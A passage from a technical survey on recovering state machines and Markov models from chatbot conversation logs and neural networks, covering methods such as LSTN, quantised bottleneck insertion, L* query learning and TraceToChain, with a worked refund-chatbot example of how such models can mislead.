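Over ten repetitions, the chatbots trained with the table improved faster and completed more tasks than those trained with the ordinary reward. They also did better than chatbots that lost five points for repeating a question. However, the new chatbot had only four kinds of action, so people first combined the learned states into four categories. The experiment is therefore evidence only for a small table that people had simplified, and only as an aid to building a chatbot.

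### Simulated conversations with known answers

Shi and colleagues' other dataset consists of weather enquiries from a simulator with a fixed structure and transition probabilities set by hand. Researchers can therefore check the transition table a method recovers against the correct one.

Shi and colleagues did this check by eye. D-VRNN found the main sequence, in which the user asks about the weather, gives a place and time, and gets a report. It also found the loops in which the system corrects simulated speech-recognition errors. The hidden Markov model left out the system's opening offer of help. DD-VRNN found an additional state, in which a user who isn't finished starts a new enquiry. Shi and colleagues don't report how close the learned probabilities were to the true ones.

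Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) measured that distance in *Structured Attention for Unsupervised Dialogue Structure Induction*. They used the same simulator for bus, restaurant, weather and film enquiries, with 800 training conversations for each. Their network resembles D-VRNN but adds structured attention. Ordinary attention weights each earlier utterance by its relevance to the current one. Structured attention treats relevance as a series of yes-or-no decisions in which neighbouring decisions influence each other. It weights each utterance by the probability of a "yes", which the forward-backward algorithm calculates.

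The learned table had ten states, a number Qiu and colleagues chose by experience, while the true table could have any number. To compare the two, they counted how often each true state $a$ coincided with each learned state $i$, and used these shares to translate the learned table $T$ into the true states:

$$T'_{ab}=\sum_{i,j}P(i\mid a)\,T_{ij}\,P(b\mid j),\qquad \text{distance}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{a,b}\big(T'_{ab}-T^{*}_{ab}\big)^2},$$

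where $T^{*}$ is the true table and $N$ is its number of states. The version of their model with BERT, a pretrained language model, as its sentence encoder came closest to the true tables. K-means did worse than the recurrent models.

The distance penalizes collapsed states but not duplicates. If a method put approvals and refusals in one state, the translated table would give both the same row, and at least one row would be wrong. If a method split approvals into three states at random, the translation would add them back together and the score wouldn't get worse, although the diagram would be harder to read.

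A method must score well on this test to serve the refund shop's purpose, but a good score is not enough. The simulator's sentences come from templates, which makes them easier to group than real ones. The true table also combines the simulated users' behaviour with the system's, so a method can recover it perfectly without separating out the policy.

### The Latent State Tracking Network

Madan and colleagues did separate the two speakers. Their Latent State Tracking Network (LSTN) is the input-output machine with the factors $p(z_i\mid z_{i-1},x_i)$ for the new state and $p(y_i\mid z_i)$ for the reply. One neural network encodes the user's turn, combines the result with a vector for the previous state, and outputs a probability for each possible new state. Another generates the reply from the new state's vector alone. LSTN has no running summary, so the earlier conversation can affect the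 reply only through the state, which takes one of $K$ values.

That restriction also makes exact EM possible. To work out which states best explain a logged conversation, the algorithm starts at the last turn and works backwards:

$$p(z_i,y_{i:N}\mid z_{i-1},\mathbf{x})=p(z_i\mid z_{i-1},x_i)\,p(y_i\mid z_i)\sum_{z_{i+1}}p(z_{i+1},y_{i+1:N}\mid z_i,\mathbf{x}),$$

where $y_{i:N}$ stands for all the replies from turn $i$ to the end. Later replies can therefore change the estimate of an earlier state. If the refund chatbot asks two customers for their order numbers in the same words but later treats them differently, the algorithm can give those early turns different states, provided that something the customers said also distinguishes them. It then adjusts both networks to make the replies and the inferred states more probable, and repeats the process. Madan and colleagues preferred this to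 the sampling that variational models rely on, because they expected sampling errors to build up from turn to turn.

Learning the parts together improved the replies. Madan and colleagues also built a version that first inferred states to explain the replies, using the whole conversation so far, and then learned the transitions between them. Its replies matched the real ones less well on every dataset, with a BLEU score of 64.1 against 74.1 on one of them. The same weakness may affect D-VRNN's table, which also describes transitions between states that the network inferred from the full context.

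#### Recoverability

A reply can be wrong because no state stands for it or because the model is in the wrong state. To separate these causes, Madan and colleagues defined recoverability. For each real reply $y$, they pick the state that makes it most probable and generate that state's most likely reply:

$$\bar z=\arg\max_z p(y\mid z),\qquad \bar y=\arg\max_{y'}p(y'\mid\bar z).$$

The recoverability score is the average BLEU score between $y$ and $\bar y$. It is roughly the highest score LSTN could get if it were always in the right state.

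The experiments compare LSTN with HRED, a neural chatbot that keeps the conversation so far in a continuous vector. The data include CADD, a collection of 986 logged conversations between users and a real in-car chatbot. They also include restaurant conversations from DSTC6, which a program generated from templates, and human-written conversations in which people recruited online played both the user and the system.

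| Conversations | Recoverability, 32 states | HRED | LSTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADD (in-car chatbot) | 80.2 | 66.2 | 57.2 |
| DSTC6 (templates) | 91.9 | 88.9 | 74.1 |
| Human-written, five sets | 13.4–21.3 | 9.3–17.9 | 6.5–15.5 |

The human-written sets overlap, since one combines three of the others. LSTN can score low on them even if its states are good, because people express the same thing in many ways and each state has only one most likely reply. The wording rarely matches, even when the meaning does. HRED also scores low on these sets.

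The CADD result is the most relevant to the refund shop. Because the chatbot used templates, always choosing the best state would reproduce much of its wording with only 32 canned replies. LSTN scored 23 points below that ideal on CADD and 18 below it on DSTC6, which suggests it was often in the wrong state. The comparison is approximate because Madan and colleagues don't say whether the LSTN replies also came from a 32-state model. A present-day chatbot that writes each reply from scratch would probably look more like the human-written sets, and a fair test of its states would have to compare kinds of reply instead of words.

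High recoverability also doesn't guarantee that the states capture the policy. If the refund chatbot's approvals and refusals shared most of their wording, a model that assigned both to a single state could still score well.

#### Editing the machine

For a 2020 conference version of the paper, Madan and colleagues turned LSTN into a diagram. They ran the model over the training conversations, assigned each turn its most likely state, and labelled each arrow between states with the user utterances that led from one to the other. They then edited the diagram by hand. For example, one CADD state covered both "I'll turn off the lights for you" and "I'll turn off the wipers for you". LSTN always gave the reply about the lights, so they split the state in two. They also combined arrows that meant the same thing, such as the many ways to reach "you're welcome".

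The table shows BLEU scores and the number of replies, out of 50, that an annotator judged suitable.

| Conversations | BLEU: HRED | LSTN | Edited | Suitable: HRED | LSTN | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 15.6 | 16.2 | 15.9 | 42 | 45 | 46 |
| Calendar | 17.9 | 15.9 | 17.3 | 40 | 40 | 44 |
| Navigation | 9.1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 39 | 34 | 42 |
| CADD | 63.9 | 58.0 | 49.7 | 27 | 31 | 43 |

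With 50 replies per model, the differences between HRED and unedited LSTN could easily be chance. Still, a model with a small number of readable states came close to one with a continuous memory. Editing raised the number of suitable replies on CADD from 31 to 43, an improvement too large to dismiss as chance.

On CADD, the same editing lowered the BLEU score by eight points. Madan and colleagues reasonably ignore this, since they wanted a better chatbot and a suitable reply can use different words from the reference. But the unedited machine is safer to rely on for inspecting the in-car assistant, because editing may remove mistakes the assistant really makes.

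### Unstable, duplicated and misnamed states

EM and neural training both start from random values, and the result can depend on those values, as Bengio and Frasconi's many failed runs showed. None of the dialogue studies compares the states learned from several random starts, so it is hard to know how much of any published diagram would reappear in a second run.

A shop can check whether the states are stable by fitting the model ten times and comparing which pairs of turns share a state, as with labels that a language model invents. If two refusals share a state in all ten runs, a reader can have some confidence in the grouping. If they share one in only five, a table from any single run is misleading. Gibbs sampling can have the same problem within one run, since a state's meaning may drift as sampling continues. Ritter and colleagues checked for this drift when they averaged samples and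 found that it did no harm.

Duplicate states are harder to judge. LSTN produced "you are welcome" from several states, which Madan and colleagues count as an error. Shi and colleagues, however, explain that D-VRNN had two states for "thank you" in the restaurant conversations because users say it after getting the restaurant's details and again when the system asks if they need anything else. What follows each state can help distinguish these cases. Merging two states loses little if they have similar words and similar rows in the table, but if their rows differ, the split probably reflects a real difference in context.

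The states come without names, so people name them afterwards. Shi and colleagues had experts read the exchanges in each state and decide what they had in common. Ritter and colleagues admit that some of their names are somewhat arbitrary, such as "answer" for one state and "response" for another. A reader who sees only the diagram may take the two for distinct acts.

A class name can also hide what a chatbot does. In Madan and colleagues' diagram for the in-car assistant, the user utterances in the class "#jazz" include "play some jazz" and "i hate jazz". LSTN may have grouped these by mistake. But it groups utterances by the change of state they lead to, so the assistant may have responded to both in the same way, which would be worth knowing. The name "#jazz" fits both explanations, and only the logged replies can show which is right.

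### Hidden states in recent work

Some research from 2025 and 2026 still applies Markov models to conversations, but the hidden states often produce something simpler than text. In *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026), the hidden state is the condition of a session with a language model, and it determines the language model's chance of completing a task in each subject area. This kind of Markov model could show that a session has moved from a reliable state to an unreliable one, but not how the language model chooses its replies.

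*Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (2026) uses a hidden Markov model as a baseline for tracking emotions through consultations. Each state produces a vector of measurements instead of words, drawn from a normal distribution centered on the state's average. EM fits the model, and the Viterbi algorithm then finds the most probable sequence of states. The researchers fix the number of states in advance and give all states the same spread because each consultation has few utterances.

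Other studies count transitions between states that researchers defined in advance, instead of inferring hidden ones. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) marks whether a particular behaviour is present in each turn of a conversation with a language model, and counts the transitions between "present" and "absent". *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (2025) counts how often simulated users move from one emotion to another after each reply from the model. These states have clear meanings and don't depend on a random start, but this approach can't find kinds of states that nobody thought to look for.

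## Extracting a state machine from the neural network itself

Someone who has the network itself, and not just its logs, can also read its activations (the numbers it computes in choosing each move) and try new conversations on it. Suppose the refund chatbot refuses two late customers in the same words, but would escalate only one of them after another complaint. A log shows this difference only if both customers complained again. The activations might reveal it before either customer complains again, and an investigator can test it by adding the complaint to both conversations.

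Researchers developed most of these methods for recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time and keep their memory in a vector of fixed length, $h_t$. With $f_t$ for the features extracted from the current input, the network computes

$$a_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(f_t, h_t).$$

*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) treats recurrent networks and finite-state machines as two cases of one general machine. A recurrent network has infinitely many states, each of them a vector. Extracting a finite-state machine therefore means sorting these vectors into a few groups while changing the outputs as little as possible.

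In 1996, Christian Omlin and Lee Giles did this by cutting the range of each number in the vector into equal intervals. Even two intervals for each of 50 numbers give $2^{50}$ possible groups, more than a quadrillion. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav tried the method on networks of that size and larger in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018). After 1,000 seconds, the machines were still incomplete. Many had over 60,000 states, but the machines covered almost no sequences of 1,000 symbols.

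### Rounding the network's memory

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, train a second network to choose the groups. Their method, quantised bottleneck insertion, has five steps:

1. Run the trained policy and record its memory vectors and input features.
2. Train one autoencoder on the memory vectors and another on the features. An autoencoder compresses a vector into a code and then reconstructs it. Here every number in the code must be −1, 0 or +1.
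3. Insert both autoencoders into the policy network, so that memory and features pass through these codes at every step. If the policy now performs worse, train it further to match the original network's action probabilities.
4. Run the new network and record which memory code follows which, for each input code. Each distinct memory code becomes a state.
5. Minimise the machine by merging states that choose the same action and behave alike from then on. Inputs that always have the same effect are merged too.

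With encoder $E$ and decoder $D$, the reconstruction of a vector $x$ is $D(\mathrm{quantize}(E(x)))$. A small change in a number usually doesn't change its rounded value, so rounding leaves no useful gradient for training. Koul and colleagues use a "straight-through" estimate, which computes the gradient as if rounding had left the number unchanged. They also use an encoder output function, $1.5\tanh(x)+0.5\tanh(-3x)$, that is flat around zero to make the value 0 easier to reach.

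They first tested the method on problems with known answers. In one set, the agent had to track a hidden mode using only the current observation, only a count of elapsed steps, or both. The method recovered the smallest correct machine in 11 of 12 trials. In three of the four trials on the hardest version, it reduced machines with between 23 and 91 states to the correct 10. In the fourth, it stopped at 50 states and 98% accuracy. Using either autoencoder alone did no harm in that trial, but their errors added up when both were used.

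Another test used the seven Tomita grammars, which are artificial languages of zeros and ones. With 16 numbers per code, the method found the smallest machine for six of them, in one case reducing 316 states to 4. With 8 numbers per code, the machine for that same language had 115 states. A poor encoder can therefore produce a large machine even when the network's behaviour is simple.

The main experiments used six Atari video games. The ranges below cover four combinations of code sizes.

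| Game | Original score | States before minimisation | States after | Score of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 21 |
| Freeway | 21 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Bowling | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 60 |
| Boxing | 100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 97–100 |
| Breakout | 773 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 377–423 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 1,040–1,430 |

Minimisation didn't change any of these scores. The losses in Breakout and Space Invaders came from inserting the autoencoders. In Breakout, this cut the score from 773 to between 25 and 85, and further training restored only about half of the original score. Koul and colleagues traced the loss to rare situations that the autoencoders reconstruct badly. After clearing the first board in Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue, but the machine doesn't press it and the game times out. A machine extracted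 from the refund chatbot could fail in the same way when a customer mentions a lawyer.

The small machines did show how the policies use memory. In Pong, each input leads to the same state whatever the previous state was, so the machine needs no memory. The Freeway and Bowling machines don't use the screen at all. The Freeway machine always moves up, and the Bowling machine plays a fixed opening followed by a loop, which is hard to notice by watching the game.

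### What minimisation hides

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found it hard to learn anything more detailed from the minimised machines. Minimisation preserves the machine's logic without regard to what its states mean. In their Pong example, game frames that look quite different to a person all lead to the same state.

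Gaps in the table make such merges easy, because a combination of state and input that never occurred can't rule one out. One of their Pong machines had 383 states and 369 input codes, and nearly all of the roughly 141,000 combinations never occurred. Suppose the refund chatbot writes "one moment, please" both while it looks up an order and while it checks a payment. The results "order found" and "payment cleared" never occur in the same situation, so minimisation could join the two waits into one state. The merged machine would still reproduce every recorded conversation, but a reader could no longer tell what the chatbot was waiting for.

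Danesh and colleagues start from the full machine and simplify only the diagram. They replace each run of states without a branch with one arrow labeled with the run's length, combine parallel arrows, and unroll loops that the policy goes through only once. This leaves the decision points, the states where the next step depends on the input. In Bowling, only 5 of 630 states were decision points.

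They then examine what drives each decision, using a method called differential attention. It takes two inputs that lead to different branches and divides the difference in the network's response among the pixels of the image. In Pong, it highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles in two almost identical images. The ball starts in a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the network was using that difference to choose between equally good routines, though the highlighting may look like a sign of sensible play.

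The last tool, functional pruning, removes branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and keeps each removal if the score stays within a set tolerance. In all seven Atari games studied, pruning removed every decision point without lowering the score. The policies responded to the screen, but they could have scored the same with a fixed sequence of moves.

Pruning keeps only the decisions that affect the score, so the pruned machine no longer describes the original policy. If the refund chatbot were stricter with customers who write in broken English but resolved just as many cases, pruning would delete the branch that shows this. The Atari result also shows why a matching score is weak evidence that a machine makes the same decisions as the network, and Koul and colleagues compare only scores in their Atari results.

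These Atari games were deterministic, so the same moves always had the same results. In a randomised spacecraft-landing task, pruning reduced the number of decision points only from 195 to 184. A second machine for this task scored 205 before minimisation and 147 after. A likely reason is that new runs reached combinations missing from the table, where merging had supplied the wrong next state. In randomised Atari games, different runs passed through mostly different states, and Danesh and colleagues couldn't tell whether their method caused this or the policies really were that fragmented.

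### Learning by queries and counterexamples

The query method of Weiss and colleagues builds on L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* uses two kinds of query. A membership query gives the network a sequence and records the output. An equivalence query proposes a complete state machine and requests a counterexample, a sequence for which the machine and the network give different outputs.

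Suppose the refund chatbot escalates at a customer's second complaint. The algorithm tries an empty conversation, one question and one complaint, and none of them leads to escalation. It therefore proposes a one-state machine that never escalates. The counterexample is "complaint, complaint", and in response L\* adds a column to its table for what happens after one more complaint:

| Customer's turns so far | Escalated now? | After one more complaint? |
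|---|---|---|
| none | no | no |
| question | no | no |
| complaint | no | yes |
| complaint, question | no | yes |
| complaint, complaint | yes | yes |

Sequences with identical rows share a state, so the machine now has three states, one each for no complaints, one complaint, and two or more complaints. A machine that merges sequences by their last label would put "complaint, question" in the same state as "question" and so would not count the earlier complaint.

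The columns approximate an exact definition of a state, which Marzouk gives using the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Two beginnings belong to the same state if every possible continuation gets the same answer after both. A finite-state machine exists for a language exactly when the language has finitely many such states.

L\* is efficient if something can answer its equivalence queries. For L#, a newer algorithm, *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) gives a bound on the order of $kn^2 + n\log m$ queries for an input-output machine with $n$ states, $k$ inputs and counterexamples of length up to $m$. Ignoring constant factors, a machine with 20 states and 10 inputs would need about 4,000 queries. *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026) states that such bounds assume a teacher with perfect knowledge of the system. In practice, a set of test sequences usually replaces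 this teacher, and the learner accepts its machine if no test finds a difference between it and the system (*Automata Learning*, 2025).

#### Checking equivalence

Weiss and colleagues use the activations to look for counterexamples. They keep a second, rough machine whose states are regions of the network's memory space, beginning with a single region. A program explores both machines in parallel. When they give different results for a sequence, the program checks the network's output to see which is wrong. If the L\* machine is wrong, the sequence is a counterexample. If the rough machine is wrong, the program usually splits one of its regions in two. The first split creates many regions, because the search might otherwise stop too early.

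This guarantees that the final machine is never more complicated than the network's own behaviour, because every counterexample is a real disagreement with the network and real inputs justify every state. The machine can still be too simple, since the two machines can agree with each other while both differ from the network.

#### Successes, and a machine that grew without improving

Weiss and colleagues' method recovered the right machine for each of the seven Tomita grammars in under two seconds. They also trained 54 networks on randomly generated languages and recovered the exact machine for 36 of the networks.

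They then tried balanced parentheses, a language that no finite-state machine can capture completely because the nesting has no limit. Each counterexample added one more level of nesting to the extracted machine, which reached eight levels within 400 seconds and agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training sequences. The search for counterexamples also found an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted, although the network had made no mistakes on its roughly 44,600 training examples. When they looked for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the machines reached only two or three levels.

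The method failed on a network trained to recognise simple email addresses. The network classified all 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples correctly, but the search soon found that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Further counterexamples enlarged the extracted machine to 134 states, but its accuracy on the training examples was close to random guessing. The next refinement didn't finish in time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small machine can represent what this network learned.

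The failed extraction was still useful because it exposed mistakes that hadn't shown up on the test set. But when the machine keeps growing, it's unclear whether a slightly larger one would fit or whether no readable machine exists.

### Controllers from recurrent policies

Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extract machines for a different reason, to get performance guarantees for planning tasks in which the agent sees only part of the situation. Given a model of the task, one can calculate a finite machine's performance exactly, whereas a neural policy's performance can only be estimated by simulation.

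Hudák and colleagues train a recurrent policy, record its runs, and build a finite-state controller in two ways. The controller has a small set of memory nodes, and the current node and observation together determine the probabilities of the next action and the next node. The first method uses a version of the Alergia algorithm that takes account of inputs. The second, SIG, trains another network, whose memory is restricted to a chosen number of nodes, to predict the policy's actions. Running this network on every combination of node and observation produces the controller. In Koul and colleagues' method, the number of possible codes grows exponentially with code length, whereas SIG limits the number of nodes from the start and allows random moves between them.

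The table shows average results, with the number of memory nodes in brackets. Higher values are better, and the last two rows are probabilities of success.

| Task | Possible observations | Neural policy | Alergia | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 (3) |
| Rocks | 2,700 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 (3) |
| Network | 3,700 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 (3) |
| Evade | 158,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 (3) |
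| Drone | 889 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 (3) |

Three nodes were enough to come close to the neural policy in all five tasks. That doesn't make the controllers easy to read, because the action also depends on the observation. The Evade controller has three nodes but up to 474,000 combinations of node and observation. Like the Atari scores, these results compare the policies' overall performance, not their individual decisions.

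The gap was larger when one policy handled many variants of a task. In an obstacle-avoidance task with 7,056 variants, the gap widened as the neural policy improved. Hudák and colleagues checked the cause by letting the second network keep a continuous memory. With that change, the second network matched the neural policy, so the loss came from the restriction to a few nodes rather than from poor training. Anyone extracting a state machine from a chatbot could run the same check.

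### Transformers and the growing context

All these tests use recurrent networks on games, control tasks and formal languages. Present-day chatbots run on transformers, which pose an additional problem. A recurrent network keeps only a memory vector of fixed length, so if two conversations leave it with the same vector, it will treat them identically from then on. A transformer's attention mechanism can draw on any earlier word at every step, so two conversations can produce the same activations now and different ones after the next turn, when a detail that hadn't mattered before becomes relevant. The amount of earlier text available to the transformer also grows with every turn.

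Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, treat the vector that a transformer uses to classify a sequence as the transformer's state. They acknowledge that the transformer has no real transitions between these states, because it processes the whole sequence at once. They therefore train a recurrent model to simulate the transitions and apply L\* to that model. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, object that the resulting states belong to the recurrent model, not the transformer. They apply Weiss and colleagues' method directly to the transformer, calculating each state from the entire sequence so far.

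For six simple languages, the extraction recovered the exact machine in 17 of 18 runs. The transformers were tiny, with one layer and vectors of 16 numbers. On a seventh language, Parity (the sequences with an odd number of ones), the transformers learned to answer correctly only for sequences shorter than those in training. Two of the three Parity extractions finished in under a quarter of a second, as if they had succeeded, but the machines agreed with the transformers on only about half of the late positions in long sequences, no better than chance. The equivalence check had evidently stopped before reaching the lengths at which they differed.

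*Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) cites a proof that transformers can simulate a finite-state machine on a sequence of length $N$ with a number of layers that grows only with $\log N$. For 1,000 symbols, that means on the order of ten layers instead of a thousand successive steps. A transformer may therefore give the same answers as a state machine without computing most of the intermediate states, so an investigator may not find them in the activations. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) studies how transformers keep track of states when they write out intermediate steps.

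Queries are the more practical option for the refund shop, particularly if it rents its model from another company and can't read the activations. But L\* assumes a finite list of inputs, so the shop would have to write each "complaint" as a sentence, and a different wording might get a different response. L\* also requires consistent answers, so the shop would need a version designed for random behaviour, or would have to repeat each query. Estimating a probability to within about ten percentage points takes around 100 repetitions, so 4,000 queries would become 400,000 conversations.

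## Testing whether the machine matches the chatbot

Researchers have several ways to measure how well a machine matches a chatbot on held-out conversations, but a bad machine can score well on each of them.

### Replay fitness

Replay fitness is the share of logged steps that a machine permits. Cho and colleagues calculate it for each test conversation and take the average.

A machine with one state, and an arrow from that state back to itself for every label, has perfect replay fitness. It allows any sequence of labels, even one in which the refund chatbot says goodbye before asking for the order number. The one-state machines that EDSM produced for Cho and colleagues all scored 1.000.

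Comparisons between chatbots have the same weakness. Cho and colleagues built one machine from the runs of four language models on the same customer-service tasks, and it replayed each model's runs with a fitness of 1.000. They take this as evidence that the harness shapes the behaviour more than the model does. But the machine contains all four models' transitions, so the score would be much the same if the models behaved quite differently. Separate machines for each model are better evidence, and Cho and colleagues report that these share a large core of transitions.

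### Rejecting false conversations

To catch machines that accept too much, Cho and colleagues also replay false conversations, made by picking labels at random or shuffling the steps of real runs. A good machine should reject nearly all of them, and the one-state machine rejects none. A machine with more states isn't necessarily stricter. On WebArena, a collection of website tasks, RPNI's machine had 382 states and accepted 75% of the shuffled runs, while the last-label machine had 25 states and accepted 0.02%.

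Rejecting false conversations isn't enough by itself. The prefix tree rejects all of them, but it also rejects real conversations that aren't in the log. The table compares three machines for the refund logs used earlier, in which the chatbot escalated only after a second check.

| Machine | Approval after a second check (real, but not in the log) | check, bye, ask-id, approve (shuffled) | Escalation after a first check (never happens) |
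|---|---|---|---|
| One state | permits | permits | permits |
| Prefix tree | stops after 5 of 7 steps | rejects | rejects |
| Last-label | permits | rejects | permits |

The last-label machine passes both tests but permits an escalation that the chatbot never makes. Shuffling a conversation usually creates several pairs of neighbouring steps that never occur in the log, and the machine rejects any conversation that contains even one. The false escalation contains no such pair, so the machine accepts it. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a machine can accept an invented run if every adjacent pair in it is real. Some of their machines also accept runs that are only partly shuffled. When they shuffled only the last 30% of each run, the WebArena machine accepted 32% of the shuffled runs.

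A harder test would join the beginning of one real conversation to the end of another at a label they share. Some of these spliced conversations would be reasonable, so the shop would have to try them on the chatbot to find out which ones it can produce.

### Predicting the next move

Held-out cross-entropy measures how much probability a machine gave to the labels that came next. The one-state machine scores poorly because it can do no better than the overall label frequencies. Oversized machines such as RPNI's also score poorly. A single step with zero probability would make the score infinite, so Cho and colleagues add one to every count before calculating the probabilities.

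Average uncertainty over a whole conversation can still hide a failure at the decision that matters most. For the chatbot that follows the return window, in a month when 80% of orders are inside it, a machine that leaves out the window has an average uncertainty of 0.82 bits at the decision, compared with 0.09 for a machine that includes it. But if the other nine steps in a ten-step conversation are routine and both machines predict them perfectly, the averages over all ten steps are 0.08 and 0.01. The difference looks negligible, although only one machine contains the shop's refund rule. The shop should therefore score the decisions it cares about separately.

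Agreement is the share of turns in which the machine's most probable move matches the chatbot's. It is easier to explain to a manager, but a machine that always predicts approval would agree with this chatbot on 80% of decisions overall and on none of the decisions about late orders.

When the chatbot chooses partly at random, a crude machine can also score higher on agreement than a second run of the chatbot would. Suppose the chatbot approves 70% of the time and refuses 30% in exactly the same conversation. A machine that always predicts approval agrees with it 70% of the time, but two runs of the chatbot agree with each other only 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$).

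If the shop can run the chatbot, it can avoid this by giving it the same conversation many times and comparing the frequencies of its moves with the machine's probabilities. A simple measure of the difference is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi_{\text{chatbot}}(a \mid h) - \pi_{\text{machine}}(a \mid s)\right|,$$

where $s$ is the machine's state after the history $h$. For a late order, the chatbot's probabilities of approval, refusal and credit are 0, 0.90 and 0.10. The machine without the return window gives 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02, so $D = 0.80$, where 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. Madan and colleagues' recoverability can't replace this comparison, because it chooses the best state after looking at the reply.

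### Stability across samples

Another common check is to build the machine several times from different samples of the log. It makes more sense to compare the transition probabilities of these machines than their number of states. A constant number of states is weak evidence, since the one-state machine has it too and the last-label rule guarantees it.

Even stable probabilities show only that the sample is large enough. If every log comes from December, all five splits will give about the same refusal rate, but that rate will be wrong for January.

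### TraceToChain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* combines several checks in one procedure, TraceToChain, designed for tool-using language-model agents. The fitted chain has two absorbing states, success and failure, which a run never leaves once it gets there. The procedure has five steps:

1. Describe each step of each run with a list of numbers, using either rules (which tool the agent called, whether it was retrying, any error code) or a sentence encoder. Then group similar steps with Ward clustering, which starts with every step in its own group and keeps joining the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups. Each group is a state, and a score of how well the groups are separated determines how many to keep.
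2. Count the transitions and add one to every count. With $c_{ij}$ transitions from state $i$ to state $j$, $c_i$ departures from state $i$ and $m$ states,
$$\hat Q_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}+1}{c_i+m+2},$$
where the 2 allows for success and failure.
3. Fit another chain that also remembers the previous state, and compare the two by the Akaike information criterion (AIC):
$$\Delta = -2(\ell_2-\ell_1)+2(k_2-k_1).$$
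Here $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the log-likelihoods of the chains with the shorter and longer memory, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are their numbers of free parameters. A positive $\Delta$ favours the shorter memory.
4. Compare how many steps successful runs took with the chain's prediction, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. The test looks at the largest gap between the two cumulative curves.
5. Calculate a 95% interval for each probability, once from a formula based on the counts and once by refitting the chain to resampled runs.

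A chain passes if $\Delta$ is positive and the KS test gives a p-value above 0.05. If it fails, the researchers advise against drawing conclusions from it and suggest splitting the log, choosing different features or using a richer model.

Smoothing matters for rare states. Suppose the agent visited one state in a six-state chain three times and went to the same next state each time. The estimated probability of that transition is $4/11$, or 0.36, although its observed frequency is 1.

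The AIC comparison also depends on the amount of data. With five states, the chain with the shorter memory has 30 free probabilities and the one with the longer memory has up to 150. AIC therefore favors the longer memory only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 120. In a small log, the increase may be less than that even if the agent depends on its earlier steps.

These checks accepted all 30 collections of simulated runs that came from a first-order chain. On 15 other simulated collections, in which the previous state also mattered, the KS test rejected none and the AIC comparison rejected all. A first-order chain can therefore accurately forecast when runs succeed even if the next state also depends on the previous one.

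In chains for seven agent frameworks, the 95% interval for a transition probability was typically about 0.11 wide, and the widest was 0.34. With intervals that wide, a difference between approval rates of 0.55 and 0.60 for the refund chatbot would mean little. The intervals also account only for chance variation in the counts, not for errors from badly chosen states or missing memory.

The main evidence for the whole procedure is a simulation of seven frameworks, in which the predicted success rates were off by at most 0.053. The researchers generated 400 runs for each framework from a known absorbing chain, added noise, fitted a new chain to half the runs and tested it on the other half. With 200 test runs, a success rate near one half has a margin of error of about 0.07, so the test could hardly have shown a smaller error.

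The simulated runs came from a Markov chain, so the first-order assumption was true by design. The researchers state that these runs don't prove real agents behave like one. They have not yet tested the method on raw runs from SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, or τ-bench, which uses simulated customers. To do so, they first need stable definitions of what to record at each step.

### Calculating the chance of success

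Fitting an absorbing chain lets us answer questions about whole conversations. Suppose the refund chatbot has two working states: "collect", in which it gathers the customer's details, and "check", in which it looks up the order.

| From | To collect | To check | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| collect | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| check | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Let $x$ be the chance of eventual success from "collect" and $y$ the chance from "check". Then

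$$x = 0.9y, \qquad y = 0.7 + 0.2x.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $x = 0.63 + 0.18x$, so $x = 0.63/0.82 = 0.768$. For larger chains, the same calculation uses a matrix. If $Q$ holds the probabilities of moving between working states and $R$ the probabilities of going straight to success, then the chances of success are

$$NR, \qquad N = (I-Q)^{-1}.$$

Each entry of $N$ is an expected number of visits. Here a new conversation visits "collect" 1.22 times on average and "check" 1.10 times. The chain also gives a 0.63 chance of success within two steps and a 0.743 chance within four.

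#### Where the answer goes wrong

The calculation assumes that a customer who returns to "collect" has the same chances as one who has just arrived. The following 820 conversations produce exactly the same table, but in them that isn't true:

| | Customers at collect | Reach check | Succeed | Return to collect | Fail at check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 820 | 738 | 558 | 180 | 0 |
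| Second attempt | 180 | 162 | 72 | 0 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 630 | 180 | 90 |

Overall, 630 of the 820 customers succeed, or 76.8%, as the chain predicts. But only 72 of the 180 who return to "collect" succeed, or 40%. A shop that used the chain to decide whether returning customers need help from a person would think they had a 77% chance of succeeding without it. Checking the average success rate for new conversations wouldn't reveal the problem, because the chain reproduces the total counts and so gets that average right.

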